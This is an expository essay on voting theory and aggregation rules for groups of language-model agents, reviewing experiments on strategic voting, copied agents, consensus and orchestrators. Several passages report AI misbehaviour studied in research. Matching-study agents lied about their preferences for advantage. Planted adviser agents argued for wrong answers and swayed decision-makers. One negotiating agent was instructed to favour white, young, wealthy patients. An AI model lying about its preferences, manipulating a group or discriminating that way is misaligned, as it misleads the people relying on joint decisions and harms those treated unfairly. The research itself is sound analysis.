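If a company wrote its agents' reward functions, it can read them instead of asking the agents what they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then does not apply, because the agents report nothing. This is an advantage over human committees, but it has three limits. The company may still need an agent's judgement about facts, which its reward function does not contain. Nobody can yet read a language model's goals from its code. And when agents have different principals, the principals can misreport instead. If Bob knows that an orchestrator will read his agent's goals, he can write exaggerated ones, and the group would then act on false information about him even though his agent is honest.

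### Experiments on strategic voting

There is little direct evidence on whether language-model agents vote strategically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, published in June 2026, reports finding no peer-reviewed study that measured how often such models find a false ballot that helps them. It describes a test with 600 five-voter elections under five voting rules. In exactly half of the elections, a false ballot can help the model. Different versions of the prompt ask for a sincere vote, ask for the best result, praise honesty or tell the model it is an expert. The paper reports only baselines, with no results from language models. A voter that submits random ballots finds a helpful false ballot in 22% of the elections where one exists, so a model would have to beat that rate to show any skill.

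*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulated elections with four small open-weight models. In each run, 100 simulated voters chose among seven candidates or parties, saw the totals and voted again. The table gives the effective number of candidates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. If two candidates each had half the votes, the effective number would be 2.

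| Model | One seat, first vote | One seat, second vote | Proportional, first vote | Proportional, second vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.89 | 2.45 | 2.99 | 2.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.61 | 1.48 | 4.84 | 2.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.22 | 2.27 | 4.40 | 2.20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.59 | 1.80 | 2.95 | 2.15 |

With one seat, nearly all the Qwen and Gemma voters who changed their vote did so strategically, switching from a candidate with little chance of winning to their favorite among those who could win. Llama voters tended to switch to whichever candidate was popular. Votes also became more concentrated under proportional representation, where a vote for a small party is rarely wasted, so some of the switching was probably conformity. The prompt warned about wasted votes and permitted strategic voting, but removing this hint made little difference.

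Better evidence comes from matching, in which agents rank possible partners and a rule assigns them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents preferences over companies, high schools or nursery schools. Five agents competed for five places, and every agent knew all the others' preferences, which made lying as easy as possible.

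When the agents chose in random order, which is a strategy-proof rule, they reported truthfully 99% to 100% of the time. Human subjects in earlier experiments did so only 40% to 60% of the time, although their instructions were different. Under deferred acceptance, another strategy-proof rule, the agents were truthful 95% of the time on two sets of preferences, compared with about 55% for humans on the same sets. The agents often lied, usually to their benefit, under the Boston mechanism, in which each school immediately accepts applicants who rank it first, so an applicant who misses their first choice can also lose their second.

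The agents did not always recognise that honesty was safe. Under top trading cycles, a more complicated strategy-proof rule, the share of truthful reports from Gemini agents was usually only 70% to 90%. Some agents named the rules and the best strategies under them in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. Well-known rules may therefore work better than obscure ones with the same guarantees.

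### Copied agents

Anonymity requires an aggregation rule to treat all agents alike, but it does not define what counts as an agent. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol want spending limits of €100, €200 and €500 for a trip, and Carol starts two more copies of her agent.

| Rule | One agent each | Carol runs three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The others can outvote Carol | Carol has 3 of the 5 votes |
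| Median | €200 | €500 |
| Random agent decides | Carol decides with probability 1/3 | Carol decides with probability 3/5 |

If Carol ran 1,000 agents, the random rule would let her decide 99.8% of the time. All three rules treat every agent equally, and the median and the random rule also give no agent a reason to lie. VCG payments are also vulnerable, because one owner could have two agents make the false claims about y that let agents 1 and 2 avoid paying.

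A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting under extra identities. According to Bonifacio and Fioravanti's *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer identified in 2008 all the false-name-proof rules that treat voters alike, treat options alike, and never make anyone regret voting. Each of these rules has a fixed probability of picking an option at random. Otherwise, it picks two options at random. If all voters prefer the same one, it wins. If they disagree, a fair coin decides.

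These rules barely respond to votes. A majority of 999 to 1 has no more effect than a tie. Even a plan that every voter ranks first wins with a probability of at most 2/3 when there are three plans and 1/5 when there are ten.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti consider a weaker requirement, under which voters must not gain by submitting identical copies of their true ballots. If voting also never hurts a voter, an extra copy of a ballot can neither help nor harm the person who submits it, so it cannot change the result. The result depends only on which rankings appear, not on how many voters submit each one. Such a rule stops Carol from gaining influence through copies, but it also gives a thousand people who sincerely agree no more weight than one person.

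Unless it uses randomness, such a rule also cannot treat all options alike. If every possible ranking appears at least once, renaming the options leaves the set of rankings unchanged, so the rule cannot choose a winner neutrally.

A more useful exception applies when the group is choosing which items to adopt and each agent's opinion of an item does not depend on the other items. The group can adopt every item that at least one agent wants, or only the items that every agent wants. For example, a company could release software only if no reviewer objects. Extra copies of a reviewer would then add no power, though every reviewer would have a veto.

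Charging for each vote, as some blockchain organisations do, also discourages copying. But a fee high enough to stop a rich principal from copying agents may keep a poor one from voting.

### Weight per principal

A simpler solution is to give each principal one vote to divide among its agents. Carol's three agents would then have a third of a vote each, and she would gain nothing by starting more. This rule is anonymous among principals, who have the claim to equal treatment, though not among agents.

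The rule needs a reliable way to identify principals, since otherwise Carol could register two false ones. It also does not settle whether a company with 1,000 employees should have the same weight as one person. When agents judge facts, weight should instead depend on how much independent evidence each agent adds, and copies of one model may add very little even if they have different owners.

Principals can also add many copies of a plan to a vote. If 60 of 100 agents support a plan but split evenly between two versions of it, a rival with 40 first places wins under plurality voting. Under instant-runoff voting, one version drops out and its supporters move to the other, which wins with 60. Instant-runoff voting satisfies independence of clones, a property the economist Nicolaus Tideman named in 1987. It requires that adding near-copies of an option, meaning options that every agent ranks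 next to one another, neither help nor harm that option. Split Cycle also has this property, but the Borda count does not. The guarantee is limited because the two versions no longer count as clones if even one agent ranks a third plan between them.

### Copies with interests of their own

Giving weight only to principals makes sense if the agents are tools. It would be unfair to agents that had morally important interests of their own. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a future with such beings in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. Digital minds could come to far outnumber humans because people could create them much faster. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, humans would then become a tiny minority of voters unless society gave up or modified democracy.

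Adding up welfare instead of votes would not avoid the problem. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans do. A rule that maximised total well-being could give them most of the resources even if they were few.

An original and its copies could share a single vote, so that nobody gains votes by copying. This seems reasonable just after the copying, when they all want the same things. But after years of different experiences, the copies might disagree as much as any other individuals, and each would have a claim to its own vote. Someone could also evade the rule by creating new minds that resemble an existing one without being exact copies. Society could instead limit how quickly anyone may create new voters, which would protect existing voters while still giving each new one an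 equal vote.

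## Experiments with language-model agents

Arrow's theorem is proved, so experiments can't confirm or refute it. They can measure how accurate an aggregation rule is, how strongly agents influence one another, and whether the situations the theorems describe arise in practice. Most of the experiments described here use questions with a known right answer. Their results can help a company choose the arrangement of agents that makes the fewest mistakes, but they offer little guidance when people want different things, such as family members choosing a holiday together.

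### Comparing voting rules

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) made an early comparison in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*. They surveyed 52 systems of language-model agents and found that most either let one agent decide or chose the answer with the most votes. To test alternatives, they built GEDI, a module that collects the agents' rankings and applies one of several voting rules to them.

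In the main experiment, ten copies of the same model each ranked the possible answers to multiple-choice questions. Zhao and colleagues counted a question as correct if the rule put the right answer first. They repeated this with eight models on three benchmarks: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU for three of the models.

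| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the ten agents, picked at random, decides | 75.6 | 60.8 | 45.0 |
| An extra agent reads the ten rankings and decides | 82.1 | 64.7 | 36.5 |
| An extra agent reads ten random rankings and decides | 70.9 | 36.9 | 32.2 |
| Most first places | 82.5 | 65.9 | 45.9 |
| Borda count | 81.9 | 65.6 | 46.3 |
| Highest total score | 80.7 | 63.0 | 37.7 |

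GPT-4 gained 6.9 points from voting, the most of any model on any benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, the best voting rule raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points, and the larger open models usually gained less than one point. Counting first places beat the extra agent in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, even though the agent had read every ranking.

Neither kind of single decision-maker is clearly a dictator in Arrow's sense, although Zhao and colleagues call both dictatorial. The randomly chosen agent changes from one question to the next, and the extra agent can respond to the rankings it reads. The ten voters were copies of one model, so the experiment could not show what happens when one agent knows much more than the others.

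The results show that Arrow's conditions are a poor guide to accuracy. Counting first places was more accurate than adopting one agent's ranking in 22 of the 24 combinations, even though only the latter satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

Voting also protected the group against faulty agents. When Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the GPT agents with agents that voted at random, most voting rules stayed accurate until four of the ten were faulty. The arrangement with an extra agent failed first, because the group's decision depended on that agent working properly. With most rules, three agents were enough to outperform a single agent.

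### Voting or talking until the agents agree

Agents can also discuss a question before deciding. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) gave three copies of Llama 3 8B different expert roles and varied only the decision rule. Under four of the seven rules, the agents voted after three rounds of discussion. Under the other three, they revised a shared answer until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them accepted it.

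| Benchmark | Type | Average score, voting | Average score, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | Knowledge | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reasoning | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 54.8 | 28.4 |

On average, voting was 13.2 points better on the reasoning tasks and consensus was 2.8 points better on the knowledge tasks. The 13.2-point advantage depends heavily on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, where the small model often didn't follow its instructions under consensus. The larger Llama 3 70B did not have this problem, and the large gap disappeared. Without MuSR, voting's average advantage on reasoning falls to 6.7 points, almost all of it from SQuAD 2.0. With the larger model, discussion rarely beat a single agent that reasoned step by step.

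Some questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer in the accompanying text, so the right response is to decline. Consensus did better than voting on these questions, especially in its stricter forms, while voting did better on questions that had an answer. A group that needs broad agreement before it answers therefore makes fewer unsupported claims but misses more correct answers. This trade-off may suit a group that reviews software releases.

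Approval voting, which lets each agent vote for as many answers as it likes, has good mathematical properties but often failed to produce a decision. The agents tended to approve nearly all of the answers, and the resulting ties left the group without a decision in 59% of cases. Kaesberg and colleagues excluded this rule from the voting averages.

Agents were more accurate when they had less contact with one another. On StrategyQA, having each agent draft an answer before discussion raised accuracy by 3.3 points. Letting voting agents see one another's latest solutions, but not exchange messages, raised it by 7.4 points. Accuracy also tended to rise with more agents and fall with more rounds of discussion. This fits the jury theorem, which assumes that the agents' errors are independent.

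### An orchestrator or a group of equals

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons and looks at how agents divide up work. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator assigned work and combined the results. In the decentralised arrangement, all the agents could message each other, and they debated until they agreed. Both had the same tools and a matched limit on total reasoning steps. The table shows the change in average score relative to a single agent.

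| Task | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repairs | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read the news, another can search company filings and a third can study a company's operations. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent can look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps, so dividing the task only adds messages between agents.

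Agents without an orchestrator did nearly as well, so the orchestrator's best result came mostly from teamwork. On command-line tasks, centralisation reduced the average score by 19.2%, while agents that worked separately gained 1.7%. The software and command-line results come from only 20 problems per combination, so small differences in them mean little.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how far mistakes spread, using the extra work visible in records of each run. The estimated factor was 17.2 for agents working separately, 7.8 for the decentralised groups and 4.4 for the centralised ones. This suggests an orchestrator catches errors before they reach the final answer. But the share of tasks that ended in failure varied much less, at about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The spread of errors also did not significantly predict success once the analysis included other team features.

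For some tasks, these results support the argument that agents need an authority to coordinate them, and for others they count against it. They do not bear on the argument from Arrow's theorem, because the orchestrator was not choosing between agents with conflicting preferences. Every team had one goal, and the score measured success at that goal. If the agents had worked for Alice and Bob, a score 80.8% higher would not show whether both had benefited.

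### Judges and shared mistakes

Copies of a model often make the same mistake, and a majority vote then selects the wrong answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with a judge model that reads all the agents' reasoning and picks an answer. Across four ways of organising the agents, the judge's average accuracy ranged from 1.1 points below majority voting's to 0.1 points above it.

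Yang and colleagues then tested an auditor that looks for the steps where the agents' reasoning diverges. The method first merges matching steps into a tree. At each fork, the auditor compares the next few steps on each branch and follows the better-supported one. They also trained it on examples in which popularity was an unreliable guide to the right branch. The table gives its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

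| Method | Majority is right | Majority is wrong, but a minority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Judge | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| Auditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

The first row is true by definition. The other two show how common shared mistakes must be before a central decision-maker is worth having. The judge loses about ten of every 100 questions that the majority gets right. It recovers only 6.7% of questions of the second kind, so it would need about 155 of them to make up for that loss. The auditor loses fewer than three and would need only about four questions of the second kind.

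The judge did much better on AMC, a set of harder competition problems, where it recovered 72.7% of the correct answers that only a minority of agents gave. A judge's value therefore depends heavily on the task. The auditor's advantage over majority voting shrank with better models. On GSM8K, it added 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen 7B. When every agent has made the same mistake, the auditor has no correct branch to choose.

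A good auditor is a strong reason to let one agent overrule a majority about a fact, but not about a holiday.

### A decision-maker swayed by its advisers

Letting one agent make the final decision does not ensure that it uses its own judgement. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent read the opinions of five others and then answered a question for the user. The researchers secretly told some of the five to argue for a wrong answer. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on social reasoning, academic questions and the choice of software tools.

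Most of the models coped with one or two misleading advisers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. When all five advisers were misleading, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. A model trained to reason at length was similarly vulnerable.

In these cases the decision-maker had full formal authority but often went along with the majority. An operator who appoints one agent to guard against a mistaken majority may therefore still get the majority's mistake, at greater cost than a vote.

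Arguments from more capable adviser models also lowered accuracy more. A single adviser was more persuasive when it wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, and on some questions the longer argument lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy by about ten points. Appeals to expertise or logic swayed that model on academic questions, but not the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

Counting votes gives every opinion equal weight regardless of length, but a decision-maker that reads the arguments may give more weight to whoever writes most, which violates anonymity in practice. This matters most when the advisers have different principals, because one principal could gain influence over a joint decision just by telling their agent to write at length.

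Ko and colleagues chose how many advisers would mislead the decision-maker, so their results measure how vulnerable it is to misleading advice, not how often advisers give such advice. The advisers' errors were also deliberate. Ordinary mistakes shared by several advisers might be less persuasive, or more persuasive if the advisers supported them with sincere and detailed reasoning.

### Agreement that does not last

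Arrow's theorem treats each agent's preferences as fixed, but agents that talk to one another may change their answers before the group decides. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13. After they read one another's reasoning, the first agent finds an error and switches to 13, the correct answer, which changes the majority from 17 to 13.

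Whoever decides when the discussion stops can therefore decide the result, much as an orchestrator can by setting the order of votes. Any voting rule takes the agents' final answers as input, and those answers depend partly on when the discussion stops.

Ruan and colleagues had a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, exchange answers and reasoning with a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, to see how often agents change their answers.

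| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 96% | 17 of 100 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 98% | 1 of 100 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 79% | 64 of 100 |
| MMLU | DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 63% | 1 of 100 |
| AIME | Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 54.4% | 70 of 90 |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 72% | 10 of 90 |

Their remedy is a procedure called Aegean, which waits for stable agreement. In one version, at least two of three agents must give the same answer in two consecutive rounds. If the majority's answer changes, say from 17 to 13, the count starts again. Once the agreement has lasted long enough, the software cancels any work still in progress. On four sets of problems, Aegean cut the average waiting time by a factor of 1.2 to 20 compared with existing methods, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5% of theirs.

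Ruan and colleagues prove that the quality of the group's answers never falls from one round to the next, assuming that an agent that reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. The exchange between Llama and DeepSeek-R1 supports this assumption only on average, and only for one weaker and one stronger partner. Ko and colleagues' results contradict the assumption for larger groups, since agents that could have answered correctly gave wrong answers after reading several bad arguments. Agents that reach stable agreement may therefore only have persuaded one another of the same mistake.

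When agents are looking for a fact, changing their answers is harmless, or even the purpose of the exchange. But when they represent people, a lasting agreement among the agents does not show that those people agree.

### Negotiating over hospital resources

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) addresses fairness directly and draws on Arrow's theorem to explain its results. Two agents discuss how to share intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and operations among eight patients when there is not enough for everyone. In each of three rounds, both agents propose a complete allocation and defend it.

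Agent A receives passages from a philosophical text that supports one of six theories of fairness, such as Mill for a utilitarian agent or Rawls for a Rawlsian one. Its partner is agent B, which has no particular theory, in half of the debates and agent C in the other half. Agent C is instructed to favour patients who are white, young, male, wealthy or citizens, whatever their medical needs. The 50 groups of patients, six theories and two partners made 600 debates, run on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

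Chaki and colleagues scored each patient by the share of the kinds of care they needed that they received in any amount. One hour of nursing therefore counted as much as twelve. They then judged the allocations by six measures, one for each theory. The Rawlsian measure is the score of the worst-off patient. Its averages for five of the theories were:

| Theory given to agent A | A, with B | B | A, with C | C |
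|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian (extra weight to the disadvantaged) | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

Agent A always did more for the worst-off patient than its partner did. But A did less for that patient when paired with C, the biased agent, than when paired with B, so C seems to have pulled A's proposals towards its own. The theory an agent had read did not reliably determine what it achieved. The Rawlsian agent did less for the worst-off patient than the prioritarian one, and the utilitarian agent did not have the best score on the utilitarian measure.

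Chaki and colleagues conclude that fairness emerges from the debate, because the agents' joint allocation can meet standards that neither agent would have met alone. The scores do not establish this, because each agent's final allocation was scored separately. In the Rawlsian debates with agent C, the two allocations scored 0.593 and 0.061. A hospital can carry out only one allocation, so someone still has to choose between the two or combine them, which is the problem an aggregation rule is meant to solve.

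Chaki and colleagues describe only one debate in full, and they present it as a failure. Agent A, which had the utilitarian text, began with an allocation that used exactly the 45 available units of one medicine. By the third round, A was giving out 50 units and B was giving out 53, an error that a few lines of code could have caught by checking the totals. The worst-off patient's score fell from 0.50 in A's first proposal to 0.25. The significance tests leave out groups of patients for which either agent exceeded the supplies.

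They cite Arrow's theorem as the reason the agents failed to agree on a fair outcome. In one passage they write that debate "navigates rather than resolves" the theorem's limits, and in another that it "sidesteps" them, but neither description fits the experiment.

Arrow's theorem covers rules that combine individual rankings of a fixed list of options into one collective ranking. The procedure here is not such a rule, because the two agents submitted proposals and arguments and the procedure produced two allocations. To find out which of Arrow's conditions it breaks, a researcher would have to define the options, collect each agent's ranking of them, and see how the result responds when one ranking changes.

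The patients' scores also use a common scale, which allows comparisons between patients that Arrow excluded. His theorem therefore does not rule out the hospital ranking allocations by the worst-off patient's score.

The experiment involves a conflict between theories of fairness. Chaki and colleagues use the example of a cake to prove that such conflicts exist. Alex enjoys each extra slice more than the last, so a utilitarian gives him the whole cake. Eli only wants to be included, so a Rawlsian must give him a piece. The conflict in the experiment would remain even if one doctor made every decision alone, with no other agent's views to combine.

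Which debates look successful also depends on the theory used to measure them, and the debates cannot show which measure the hospital should use. Agent C's allocations were best for the worst-off patient when its partner was prioritarian. That same setting produced the lowest of C's five scores, 0.167, on the care-ethics measure, which gives more weight to vulnerable patients.

Good outcomes cannot show that a procedure escapes Arrow's theorem, however many there are. A group might use majority voting 600 times without producing a cycle, but the rule would still produce one for certain combinations of three rankings. To show that a procedure escapes the theorem, a study has to identify which of the theorem's conditions the procedure gives up.

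### How often rankings form cycles

How much cycles matter in practice depends on how often they occur. Most experiments with language-model agents cannot measure that frequency because each agent gives only one answer instead of a ranking.

Zhao and colleagues did collect full rankings, and their accuracy figures indirectly show that some questions had no answer that beat every other answer in a pairwise majority vote. Two of their voting rules, minimax and ranked pairs, choose such an answer whenever there is one, so their choices can differ only when a cycle or a tie leaves none. The largest difference between the two rules' accuracies was 0.6 percentage points, for GLM-4 9B on MMLU-Pro, so no answer beat all the others on at least about 0.6% of those questions.

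The true share could be much higher, since the two rules may choose the same answer despite a cycle, or choose different wrong ones. With ten voters, some of the cases may also be ties. Copies of one model answering factual questions are likely to agree more than agents with different principals.

A more useful test would start with the preferences of real people, such as families planning a trip. Each person's agent would rank the same three or more plans, listed in shuffled order, and researchers would count how often no plan beat each of the others in a majority vote. If that happened in one decision out of 100, a family could use majority voting and toss a coin when it failed. If it happened in one out of five, the method for breaking cycles would decide many of the family's holidays, so its members would have good reason to discuss that method in advance.
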